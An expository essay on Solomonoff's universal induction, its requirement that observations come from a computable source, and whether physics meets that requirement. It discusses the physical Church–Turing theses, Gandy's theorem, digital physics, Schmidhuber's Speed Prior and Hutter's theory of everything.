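# Whether the physical world is computable, and what that means for universal induction

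## What universal induction is and what it assumes about the world

Universal induction, or Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical theory of prediction. It describes a single method that starts with no knowledge of what produces a sequence of observations and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1964 and proved in 1978 that the method's probabilities converge on the correct ones whenever the source of the observations is computable. This means, roughly, that a computer program with unlimited time and memory could calculate the source's probabilities. The proof covers only computable sources, so anyone who wants to apply the theory to the physical world has to ask whether the world is computable in this sense.

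### Predicting a sequence bit by bit

The theory deals with strings of 0s and 1s, which can encode any record of observations. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, curve fitting and other inductive problems all reduce to predicting the next symbol of a sequence.

A probability law over infinite sequences, or measure, is a function μ that gives each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. The empty string has probability 1, and the probability of x is split between its two continuations, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). The probability that a 1 follows x is μ(1|x) = μ(x1)/μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of n bits has probability 2^(−n). A measure can also put all its probability on one sequence, such as the binary digits of π, so deterministic sources are a special case.

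### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an abstract computer with a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it as part of the input. A real number is computable if some Turing machine can approximate it to any requested accuracy and then stop. A measure μ is computable if a single Turing machine can do this for μ(x), given any string x.

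Some programs never stop, and the halting problem is to determine which ones. No program can do this in every case. Suppose a program H could. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p, uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own text, and then runs for ever if p stops, or stops if p runs for ever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. Running a program for long enough will reveal that it stops, if it does, but there is no general way to confirm that a program will never stop.

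### Mixtures, dominance and regret

Suppose a forecaster has a list of hypotheses μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on, each of them a measure, and gives each a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The Bayesian mixture of the list is the weighted sum

ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(x).

Predicting with ξ(1|x) amounts to averaging the hypotheses' predictions while moving weight, after every bit, towards those that gave that bit a high probability. Since no term of the sum is negative,

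ξ(x) ≥ wᵢ μᵢ(x) for every string x and every i.

This property is dominance: ξ gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that μᵢ gives it.

Dominance controls how badly the mixture can do. A common score for a forecast is its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a forecast of one half costs one bit either way, while a forecast of 99% costs about 0.014 bits if right and 6.6 bits if wrong. The conditional probabilities along a string x multiply together to give ξ(x), so the mixture's total loss on x is −log ξ(x). Its regret against μᵢ, the excess of its total loss over that of μᵢ, is then

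−log ξ(x) + log μᵢ(x) = log [μᵢ(x)/ξ(x)] ≤ −log wᵢ.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves the bound in the same way. The bound holds for every string, whatever produced it, and does not grow with the string's length. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of 1/1,024 can never beat the mixture by more than ten bits in total.

### Why the class contains semimeasures

The natural next step would be to mix all computable measures. There are only countably many programs, and therefore only countably many computable measures, so the mixture exists mathematically. But no program can list these measures.

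No program can list all and only the computable measures. The reason goes back to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that defeats it by running the predictor at each step and appending a bit to which it gives a probability of no more than about one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor loses about a bit or more at every step forever. So no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. But if a program could list the computable measures, one could calculate their mixture to any accuracy by adding up enough of the list, and that mixture would be a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence. The underlying obstacle is the halting problem, because no procedure can go through all programs and remove the ones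 that stall.

Solomonoff's own presentation was not fully rigorous here. Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, supplied the framework now in use, which keeps the programs that stall. It uses monotone machines, which read input bits from left to right and write output bits that they never erase. For a machine whose input bits are fair coin flips, ν(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Suppose a machine prints 0s forever if the first input bit is 0, but prints a single 1 and then calculates without printing anything more if the first input bit is 1. Then ν(0) and ν(1) are both one half, but ν(10) and ν(11) are both zero, so the probabilities of all two-bit beginnings add up to only one half. A function like ν, for which ν(x0) + ν(x1) may be less than ν(x), is called a semimeasure. It is easy to list all monotone machines, because this requires only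 a list of their rule tables and no guarantee about how they behave.

Such a semimeasure need not be computable, but it is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate it from below. The program tries more and more inputs for more and more steps, and whenever a new input of length n makes the machine print a string beginning with x, it adds 2^(−n) to its estimate of ν(x). The estimate rises towards the true value and never exceeds it. The program never shows how far the estimate still has to rise, because an input that has not yet made the machine print a string beginning with x may still do so.

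Writers disagree about what the lost probability means. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an online exposition, likens it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg finds such readings strained, since one could encode the end of the universe in the bits like any other event. He regards semimeasures as a formal necessity for making a list possible.

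### Two definitions of the universal mixture

Solomonoff's predictor, M, has two definitions that look quite different. One runs a universal monotone machine U on coin flips and takes M(x) to be the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

where the sum runs over the inputs p that make U print a string beginning with x, leaving out any p that would still do so without its last bit. Every further bit halves a program's contribution, so short programs count for most. This is close to the original idea: Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, set the prior probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs with which a universal Turing machine produces it, although he offered few rigorous results.

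The other definition is a Bayesian mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A thousand 9s in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, whereas a typical random number of a thousand digits has no description much shorter than itself. For a semimeasure ν, the program must approximate ν from below. The programs must also mark their own end, which ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1.

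The definitions agree up to a constant factor because a universal machine's input begins with a description of some machine to imitate, and the rest of the input goes to the imitated machine. Coin flips produce a given description of d bits with probability 2^(−d), and the imitated machine then turns further flips into output according to its own semimeasure. Flipping coins is therefore equivalent to picking a hypothesis at random, with a strong preference for short descriptions, and then sampling from it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* makes the agreement exact by weighting each hypothesis by the combined probability of all its descriptions, instead of that of the shortest alone.

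Since M is a mixture, it dominates every member of its class. For every computable measure μ, M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), so M's regret against μ is at most K(μ) bits, up to an additive constant. Both K and the constant depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing machines alters K by no more than the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other, but Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, however complex, some contrived machine gives it a complexity of 1. They assume a "natural" machine and admit that nobody has rigorously defined one.

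M is not computable, because it learns every computable sequence and, by Putnam's argument, no computable predictor does. A program can only approximate its predictions, with no bound on the remaining error. Sterkenburg takes this as a reason to doubt that semimeasures achieve much. He argues that if the predictor will be incomputable anyway, the plain mixture over computable measures is just as reliable and rests on a more natural assumption about the data. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) sets out the case for the larger class of semimeasures, which is that M belongs to the class it dominates, so a program can at least approximate M(x) itself from below.

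### The convergence theorem

Let μ be a computable measure and draw a sequence from it. At each step t, compare M's probability for the next bit with the true one. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 limits the squares of these differences, added up over all steps and averaged over the sequences that μ might produce:

Σₜ E[(M(1|past) − μ(1|past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) + constant.

The proof has three parts. First, the squared difference between the two forecasts at any step is at most half their relative entropy, which is M's expected excess log loss at that step in natural-logarithm units. Second, because conditional probabilities multiply, these excess losses over the first n steps add up to the expected value of ln [μ(x)/M(x)], which is M's expected regret on a string of n bits. Third, dominance limits this regret to at most K(μ) · ln 2, so the total expected squared difference is at most half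 of that, which is the bound.

Suppose the shortest program for μ is 1,000 bits long. The total expected squared error is then at most 0.5 × 0.693 × 1,000, or about 347, plus the constant. This limit applies however long the sequence is, even if it never ends. An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the terms shrink towards zero, so with probability 1 M's forecasts converge on the true probabilities. The theorem does not require the observations to be independent or their statistics to stay the same over time.

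How quickly this happens is less clear. Hutter notes that the expected number of steps with an error larger than ε is at most the total divided by ε². In the example, leaving the constant aside, M's forecast would be off by more than 0.1 at no more than about 34,700 steps on average, but the theorem does not limit when those steps come. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, Solomonoff (2003) concluded that the errors must fall faster than 1/n, where n is the number of bits so far. That does not follow, because the errors need not shrink steadily. Isolated large errors can keep occurring at ever longer intervals while the total stays finite. Hutter pointed this out about a similar claim in a textbook.

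### Where the proof needs a computable source

Two of the proof's three steps, the inequality between squared error and relative entropy and the adding up of losses, hold for any source. The third step, dominance, depends on computability. Solomonoff wrote that the theorem "hinges on" the fact that, if μ is computable, the ratio of the predictor's probability to μ(x) stays above some positive constant that does not depend on x. That constant is the weight of μ in the mixture. A measure that no program can calculate or approximate from below has no weight there and no finite K(μ), so the theorem sets no finite limit on the total error. M might still predict such a source well, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

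The requirement is weaker than it may sound. It applies to the probabilities, not to the outcomes. An infinite sequence of fair coin flips is almost certainly not computable, but the fair-coin measure is about as simple as a measure can be. The program for μ can also be arbitrarily slow, even needing longer than the age of the universe for each bit.

Realizability is the assumption that the true source is among the hypotheses under consideration. Every Bayesian convergence result of this type relies on it, and for M it means assuming that the source is computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which applies universal mixtures to several agents learning at once, still explicitly assumes that the true sequence comes from a computable measure.

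Universal induction assumes that its data come from a computable probability measure, which proponents consider a very weak assumption. According to Rathmanner and Hutter, the class of computable measures "includes essentially any conceivable natural environment". They cite the Church–Turing thesis and argue that scientific models consist of precise rules, which one can always turn into an algorithm. They think quantum mechanics fits too, as long as the machine running the algorithm has a source of random bits.

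The Church–Turing thesis, as Rathmanner and Hutter word it, is about what a human being can compute with a fixed procedure. Concluding that nature is computable requires a separate, physical thesis, of which there are several versions. A function can also be precisely defined even though no machine can compute it, such as the one that assigns 1 to every program that stops and 0 to every other program. Rathmanner and Hutter add that one could include noncomputable environments in the mixture without changing its predictions, since their prior weight would be zero. That is true, but a hypothesis with zero prior weight keeps zero weight whatever the evidence.

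The argument from scientific models is the most substantial of these, though it may reflect scientists' tools as much as the world they describe. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, was not "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Sterkenburg, who quotes him, treats the restriction to computable sources as an inductive assumption like any other and calls the view that nature always satisfies it "hard to evaluate".

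## What it means to say that the physical world is computable

The thesis that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936 is about what people can calculate. A "computer" was then a person who calculated by rote, and Turing analysed what such a person does. Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that the person writes symbols from a finite alphabet on squared paper, takes in a limited number of squares at a time, and has a finite number of states of mind, since an infinite number would include some too alike to tell apart. A Turing machine can reproduce every step of such work. The mathematical Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate every function that a person could calculate in this way with unlimited time and paper.

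The Church–Turing thesis implies nothing about stars or atoms. Turing's argument relies on human limits, such as writing one symbol at a time, that other physical systems need not share. Copeland (2017), in *Physical Uncomputability*, says it is a mistake to infer from the thesis that the physical world is computable, and considers it an open question whether it is.

### Three physical theses

Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, distinguish three claims about physics. From weakest to strongest, they are:

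- The physical computation thesis: every function that a physical computing system calculates is Turing-computable.
- The simulation thesis, which they name after Church, Turing and the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.
- The total physical computability thesis: a universal Turing machine can calculate every physical aspect of the behaviour of every physical system to any specified accuracy.

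The physical computation thesis could be true even if the simulation thesis is false. If no Turing machine could simulate some natural process, such as a wave, the simulation thesis would be false. The physical computation thesis would be false only if the process also counted as computing, which a wave normally does not. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, proposes a usability constraint, under which a process counts as computing only if a finite observer can use it to obtain values of a function that they want to know. He argues that nobody has shown that the proposed counterexamples satisfy this constraint.

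The total thesis covers not only simulation but also questions about a system's entire future. A Turing machine can simulate another one step by step, but it cannot always work out whether the other machine will ever stop. If whether a machine ever stops counts as a physical aspect of its behaviour, the total thesis fails in any world that could contain a computer with unlimited memory. It also fails if some system can produce random digits without end, since Church showed that such sequences are not computable. A probabilistic version of the thesis, which gives the Turing machine a supply of random bits, avoids this second problem.

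Wolpert and Korbel (2025) point out in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that nobody knows which of the three theses, if any, is true. Borsten and Kim (2026) add in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* that every physical theory has its own version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which may hold for one theory and fail for another. A proof about Newtonian mechanics therefore does not show whether the thesis holds for quantum theory or for the actual world.

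### Deutsch's principle and quantum computers

*Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) proposed a stricter form of the simulation thesis, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The principle is that a universal computing machine operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. A simulation is perfect if no series of experiments could distinguish the machine's outputs from the system's, even statistically. A machine operates by finite means if only a finite part of it moves at each step, the motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and the rule for the motion has a finite description.

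Deutsch held that Turing machines, which operate by finite means, violate the principle in a continuous world. In classical physics, a ball can be at any point on a line. These points form a continuum, but a Turing machine has only countably many finite inputs, so most starting positions have no corresponding input. The machine can still approximate the ball's motion to any desired accuracy, which is enough for the simulation thesis but is not perfect simulation.

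Deutsch instead proposed a universal quantum computer. Its bits can be in superpositions, which are combinations of 0 and 1 whose weights, called amplitudes, can vary continuously. He argued that it could perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space, which roughly means a system with a finite number of distinguishable states.

A quantum computer may be much faster than a Turing machine at some tasks, but it cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. It takes 2ⁿ amplitudes to describe n quantum bits. A Turing machine can store approximations to all of them and update the list by matrix multiplication. The list has about 10¹⁵ entries for 50 quantum bits and doubles with each additional bit, but the calculation still finishes.

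The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle does not guarantee that probabilities are computable. The program for Deutsch's machine can include a bit in a superposition with any angle θ, which lets the machine output a 0 with probability cos²θ. Since θ can be any real number, this probability can be noncomputable. Deutsch counted this as an advantage, because the machine can perfectly simulate random systems whose probabilities no Turing machine can calculate. A world with such systems could therefore obey the principle without being a computable source, and Solomonoff's convergence theorem would not cover it.

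Deutsch regarded his principle as an empirical claim about physics and saw no logical reason why it had to be true. A theory might predict a device that solves the halting problem, and an ordinary computer could refute that theory by running a program to completion after the device had indicated that it would never halt. He also thought that the principle underlay the original Church–Turing thesis, because it would be hard to call a function naturally computable if nature did not allow anyone to compute it. Timpson (2004), in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, argues that this is a mistake. Turing's thesis does seem independent of which devices physics allows, since a new device would not change what a person can compute with pencil and paper.

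### Gandy's theorem

Robin Gandy, a student of Turing's, tried to derive computability from more basic physical assumptions. His 1980 theorem concerns discrete, deterministic machines. It assumes that the parts of a machine cannot be smaller than some minimum size and that no influence can travel faster than light.

Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate the theorem with five assumptions:

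- A finite region of space has only finitely many possible states.
- There is a fixed time T over which the new state of a region depends only on what was within one unit of distance.
- The law is the same everywhere.
- The law is the same at all times.
- At the start, all of space outside some finite region is in a standard blank state, and only a finite region is ever non-blank.

It follows that a Turing machine can calculate the state of the whole world at times T, 2T, 3T and so on. This is because space can be divided into unit cubes, and the next state of each cube depends only on its own state and those of the 26 cubes around it. If each cube has two possible states, these 27 cubes have 2²⁷ possible arrangements, or about 134 million. A table that lists the central cube's next state for each arrangement therefore contains the entire law, and the same table works for every cube at every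 step. The initial state is a finite list of the cubes that are not blank. A Turing machine can store the table and the list, and apply the table repeatedly.

Gandy's theorem does not cover Newtonian mechanics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed, and he regretted this. He also excluded analogue and random devices from the start. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computation*, describe another case it does not cover, in which two machines share a tape and one prints only 1s while the other prints only 0s. Each machine is perfectly predictable by itself, but the sequence on the tape can be noncomputable if the intervals between their actions follow a noncomputable schedule. Arrighi and Dowek's version of the theorem excludes this case by requiring a uniform law.

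There is some physical evidence that the density of information is bounded. Deutsch cites the thermodynamics of black holes, which implies that a system enclosed by a surface of area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant. But Gandy's assumption of finitely many states conflicts with quantum theory, since even one quantum bit has a continuum of states.

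Arrighi and Dowek therefore prove a quantum version. They require that a measurement on a finite region have only finitely many outcomes, and they apply the speed limit to the density matrix, which gives the probabilities of all measurements on a region. They also exclude noncomputable amplitudes by restricting amplitudes to numbers that ordinary arithmetic can build from the rationals and finitely many algebraic numbers such as √2.

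Arrighi and Dowek's result reconciles Deutsch's conclusion about quantum computers with an observation by the physicist Michael Nielsen. The basic postulates of quantum theory allow any unitary evolution, which is roughly any reversible one that preserves total probability. Nielsen observed that one such evolution takes a whole number i and a bit, and flips the bit if and only if program i stops. Deutsch's conclusion covers machines that work by finite means, whereas Nielsen's example uses everything the postulates allow. Arrighi and Dowek's assumptions rule out this evolution because a bounded region would need infinitely many distinguishable states to hold every possible i, and if i were spread across space, the bit would have to respond instantly to digits arbitrarily far away.

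Two of the assumptions, the restriction on amplitudes and the blank background, come close to assuming computability outright. Arrighi and Dowek describe the blank background as just a way of stating that the initial configuration is computable. The theorem still establishes that a local, uniform law with a bounded density of information cannot turn a computable initial configuration into a noncomputable later one.

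### Five places where noncomputability could enter

Noncomputability could enter the world through its law, the constants in the law, the initial state, the outcomes of chance events, or the record that an observer receives. Small examples show that these sources are independent. In the examples, all programs are numbered from 1, and h(n) is 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever. No Turing machine can calculate h. The world is an endless row of cells, also numbered from 1, each containing a 0 or a 1. The examples concern records that can grow without limit, because any finite record can be computed by a program that contains it and prints it.

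The law is noncomputable if, for instance, cell n flips at the first step exactly when h(n) is 1. A row that starts as all 0s then contains the solution to the halting problem after one step. Arrighi and Dowek use a similar example to show that Gandy's theorem requires the same law to apply everywhere.

A simple law can also contain a noncomputable constant. Suppose that a pointer starts at the top of a dial and turns by the same fraction c of a full circle at every step, while an observer records which half of the dial it is in. Let c be the number whose binary digits after the point are 0, h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on. Because c is less than one half, the record shows how many full turns the pointer has made, and dividing this by the number of steps gives c to within one over the number of steps. A program that predicted the record could therefore calculate c, but no program can do that.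 Deutsch mentions a related idea of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that the first few digits of one physical constant could encode the answers to all the "interesting" undecidable questions of a formal system.

Suppose that in the initial state, cell n contains h(n), and that every cell copies its right-hand neighbour at each step. An observer watching cell 1 sees h(1), h(2), h(3) and so on, although the law is trivial and has no constants.

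Chance outcomes can be noncomputable even if everything else is as simple as possible. Suppose a fair coin determines the content of cell 1 at each step. There are only countably many programs, so only countably many sequences are computable, and each has probability zero. The sequence of outcomes is therefore noncomputable with probability 1, although the fair-coin measure is computable.

Suppose the row of cells runs every program side by side under a computable law, from a computable start and with no randomness. A record whose nth entry is h(n) would still be noncomputable, although it describes only what happens in the row. An ordinary observer could never complete the entry for a program that runs forever, because the wait would never end. Shagrir and Pitowsky, in *Physical hypercomputation and the Church-Turing thesis*, describe a device compatible with general relativity that could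 get around this limit, while Borsten and Kim argue that quantum effects prevent such devices.

A record can also be computable when what it records is not. If the observer of the dial sees c to only three decimal places, the record is computable whatever the remaining digits are.

### What universal induction needs

Universal induction requires only that the observer's record come from a computable measure, meaning that a single program can calculate the probability of every possible beginning of the record.

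This requirement is weaker than the total thesis. It does not require individual chance outcomes to be computable, and it does not cover anything that leaves no trace in the record. In the coin example, the total thesis fails without its probabilistic amendment, but universal induction still works.

The simulation thesis is a different claim, and neither implies the other. In the example of the noncomputable initial state, a program can simulate any finite stretch of cells if it has their contents built in, but no single program can predict the whole record. Conversely, a noncomputable process in a distant galaxy would refute the simulation thesis without affecting an observer who never receives a signal from it. The physical computation thesis does not guarantee that an observer's record comes from a computable source either. A star that flickered in a noncomputable pattern would be consistent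 with that thesis if the star did not count as a computer, but an astronomer's record of the flickering would not have a computable source.

In *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions*, Pérez Castillo (2026) proposes a thesis closer to what induction needs. It covers only reproducible laboratory procedures that stop after finitely many steps and produce a finite report, such as measuring the solubility of a substance under fixed conditions. He assumes, but does not claim to prove, that a Turing machine can reproduce these reports. If repeated runs give different reports, the thesis is that a program with access to random bits can generate reports with the right probabilities.

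Such a program makes the probabilities computable if it stops with probability 1. One can run it on longer and longer strings of random bits, add up the probability of each report, and finish when the total for all reports is close enough to 1. If one program could do this for records of every length, universal induction would have the computable source it needs.

Physics may not satisfy even this requirement. The physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle, quoted in nLab's *computable physics*, argued that the numbers one can measure are computable in the familiar theories of physics, but that a theory could make predictions even if some of its measurable numbers were not computable. They noted that some formulations of quantum gravity contain candidates for such numbers.

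## Digital physics as a reason to trust the universal prior

Digital physics is the hypothesis that the universe is a computation. If it is true, every observer's record ultimately comes from a program, which appears to give universal induction the computable source it needs. Some supporters go further and argue that Solomonoff's universal mixture, M, gives the correct probabilities for what an observer will see.

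### The universe as a program

The German engineer Konrad Zuse, who built one of the first programmable computers, proposed in 1967 that the universe is a cellular automaton, a regular array of cells that each have a finite number of possible states and all change together. A single rule determines each cell's next state from only its own state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest case, each cell in a row contains a 0 or a 1 and has two neighbours. A cell and its neighbours then have eight possible arrangements, so eight bits specify the entire rule. As Lloyd (2013) recounts in *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam had already shown that cellular automata can perform any computation that a Turing machine can. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin and the physicist Stephen Wolfram later developed Zuse's idea.

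In *The New AI* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a short program that runs all programs. It gives the first program every second step, the next program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. If our universe is computable, its history is among the outputs, so the program can compute it without our knowing its rule. It produces each universe as quickly as that universe's fastest program, apart from a constant factor that may be huge.

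The cosmologist Max Tegmark holds that the physical world is a mathematical structure. His computable universe hypothesis, published in 2008, is that computable functions define this structure. Here computation describes the relations within the world, and nothing has to run the world step by step. In an earlier version of his theory, Tegmark gave all mathematical structures equal statistical weight. Schmidhuber objected in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* that this is impossible, because equal positive probabilities for infinitely many structures would add up to more than 1.

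### Finite information and computable laws

The main physical evidence for digital physics is that a finite region seems to hold only a finite amount of information. The Bekenstein bound limits the entropy of a system with energy E inside a sphere of radius R to 2πkRE/ħc, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dividing by k ln 2 converts this to bits. One kilogram of matter inside a sphere of radius one metre can hold at most about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits.

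Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, also estimated how many operations the universe can have performed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, implies that a system with average energy E above its lowest level can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second. Lloyd applied this limit to all the matter from which light could have reached us since the big bang, and got a total of about 10¹²⁰ operations. He estimated that this matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits, or that the total would be about 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can store information too.

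These figures are an upper limit on how much computation the universe could have done, and they indicate how large a quantum computer would have to be to simulate it. Lloyd adds that if one chooses to regard the universe as performing a computation, the figures also measure that computation. But they are not an independent reason to regard the universe that way.

In *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Özkural (2015) draws the much stronger conclusion that Solomonoff's convergence theorem applies to every physical system in the observable universe. Özkural argues that any system of finite size and energy has finite entropy, and that finite entropy corresponds to a computable probability distribution.

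Finite entropy does not imply computable probabilities. A single cell that contains either 0 or 1 never holds more than one bit. But if it contains h(n) at step n, where h(n) is again 1 if program n stops and 0 if it runs forever, no program can compute its history. The same problem arises under an unchanging law if the cell becomes 1 at each step with the same noncomputable probability c. The Bekenstein bound limits the number of states, not how one state leads to the next. Özkural also argues that a variable storing a random real number would contain infinite information and break the bound. But the cell does not store c, which is part of the law.

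Finite information implies computability for a deterministic system with a fixed number of states and an unchanging law, because a finite table can contain the whole law. However, a system of 10⁹⁰ bits has 2^(10⁹⁰) states, and a table with that many rows might be impossible to compress into a shorter program. M's error bound would then be too large to guarantee anything about any record an observer could collect. To obtain a compact law, Arrighi and Dowek had to assume that the law is local and the same at all places and times.

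### From programs to the universal mixture

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, builds on Schmidhuber's work to argue from a computable universe to M. In outline, the argument is:

1. The history of the universe is the output of a program on a universal machine.
2. This program is a random one, and shorter programs are likelier.
3. A second random program extracts the observer's record from the history.
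4. Therefore, the probability that the record begins with x is M(x), up to a constant factor.

The conclusion follows because coin flips that supply both programs amount to one long random input, as in the coin-flip definition of M.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Hutter derives it from what he calls the universal self-sampling assumption, which treats all programs of up to L bits as equally likely and then lets L grow without limit. This favors short programs, even though most programs of up to L bits are nearly L bits long, because a program can have unread bits after its end. If a program has l bits, about 2^(L−l) longer versions of it behave identically. With L = 100, a 20-bit program has about 2⁸⁰ versions and a 30-bit program about 2⁷⁰, so the output of the 20-bit program is about 1,000 times as likely.

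Premise 1 does not support premise 2, because the universe could be the output of a program that was not selected at random. Even if every program were run, we would still have to decide how likely an observer is to be in each resulting universe. Hutter's defence is that, if we knew only that the universe was computable, treating all programs alike would be a reasonable starting point. That is a principle about what to believe in ignorance, and physical evidence for digital physics does not bear on it.

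Universal induction does not require premise 2. If the universe is computable and a computable process extracts the observer's record, the record has a computable source. M's predictions then converge on the correct ones, regardless of where the program came from. Premise 2 adds a reason to expect a short program, and therefore few errors.

Hutter's rough guess is that a program of about 20,000 bytes would be enough for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. That length would limit M's total expected squared error to about 5,500, plus a constant. The estimate does not include the outcomes of chance events. *Introducing the Computable Universe* (2012) reports that Zuse, Fredkin and Wolfram expect a short program to generate everything, while on Lloyd and Deutsch's quantum view the universe's history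 may have no such short description. Universal induction can work in either case, since it requires only a program for the probabilities.

### The Speed Prior

M does not depend on how long a program runs. Schmidhuber considers this implausible if whatever computes the universe has limited resources, and proposes the Speed Prior, S, instead. He postulates that when everything is computed by the fastest method, the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute is inversely proportional to t.

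One can define S by a procedure that uses coin tosses. The procedure tosses a coin until it lands heads, and allows 2^i steps if this takes i tosses. It then runs a universal machine, tossing the coin for each new input bit and halving the allowance each time, and stops when the machine has used up its allowance. S(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Suppose two programs of the same length print the same string, one in a million steps and the other in a trillion. They contribute equally to M, but the slower one contributes only about a millionth as much to S. Unlike M, S is computable to any accuracy.

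S has the disadvantage that it does not dominate every computable measure. Schmidhuber shows that S(x) is at most 2^(−Kt(x)), where Kt(x) is the smallest possible sum of the length and the logarithm of the running time of a program that prints x. Most strings of n coin flips have no program much shorter than n bits, and printing them takes at least n steps. S therefore gives them a probability lower than the fair coin's 2^(−n) by a factor of roughly n or more. This factor grows without bound as n increases, and so does the regret of S against the fair-coin measure. Schmidhuber accepts this because he assumes that apparently random events are really pseudorandom.

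Schmidhuber also uses S to predict that the probability of the universe lasting 2ⁿ times longer than it has so far is at most 2^(−n), or about one in a thousand for n = 10. He also predicts that large-scale quantum computers will not work well, because they would require exponentially growing resources. At least the second prediction allows an experimental test of the theory.

Both M and S are compatible with a universe that is the output of a program, so digital physics alone cannot justify choosing M over S. Schmidhuber argues for S partly by considering what a "Great Programmer" with limited resources would do. *Can we debug the Universe?* (2009) objects that Zuse's theory is a kind of digital theology with a computer in place of God, and this objection seems to apply at least as well to Schmidhuber's argument.

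### The cost of locating an observer

A short program for the universe is not necessarily a short program for one observer's data, because the universe contains so much else. Hutter illustrates this with the string 11011100101110111…, the whole numbers written consecutively in binary. A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite record, including any digital description of our universe. But finding a particular record requires an address about as long as the record itself, so the program is a theory that predicts nothing. Similarly, finding our universe among the outputs of the program that runs all programs requires specifying our universe's own program.

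Hutter therefore judges a theory by the combined length of the program for the universe and the program that extracts the observer's data. Specifying the observer's location within our universe can take fairly few bits. He estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have existed, so it takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Another 3 bits identify the Earth among eight planets, and 33 bits identify one person among seven billion.

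Even picking one event among Lloyd's 10¹²⁰ operations takes only log₂(10¹²⁰) ≈ 399 bits. Each additional bit raises the error bound by (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35, so these bits raise it by about 138, which is small compared with the 5,500 for the laws of physics. Doubling the number of events adds only one bit, but in an infinite universe no fixed number of bits would be enough for every observer.

Besides locating the observer, the second program must follow the observer through time and translate physical states into bits, for example by specifying which electrical charges in a camera count as 1s. Hutter does not estimate how long this additional part would be. If it has a finite length, M still converges, but the most likely record is the one with the shortest combined description, which need not come from the simplest universe. Hutter proves that we are most likely to be in the simplest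 universe consistent with our observations, but his proof avoids this problem by assuming that observers see their whole universe.

The address could grow forever under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, so identifying one observer's branch takes one more bit for each fifty-fifty outcome. This does not make M's regret grow without limit, because a forecaster who knew the correct probabilities would also lose one bit each time.

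### Objections to digital physics

A cellular automaton with a fixed grid appears to conflict with special relativity. The grid has preferred directions and its cells all update at the same moment, whereas relativity has no preferred state of uniform motion and no universal present. One possible reply is that relativity is only approximately true and fails at the scale of the cells. A better reply for universal induction is that the world can be computable without being a grid. A Turing machine can calculate events in any convenient order, and its steps do not have to correspond to moments of physical time.

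Bell's theorem is a more serious problem for Zuse's proposal. Measurements on distant entangled particles are correlated in ways that no local classical model can reproduce. Lloyd concludes that the universe is not a classical cellular automaton, although it may be a quantum one if physics has a shortest relevant distance. Schmidhuber replies that Bell's theorem does not rule out a deterministic computation, because a program could link distant events. Both answers are compatible with computable probabilities. Simulating a quantum automaton on an ordinary computer takes exponential time, which matters for the Speed Prior but not for M.

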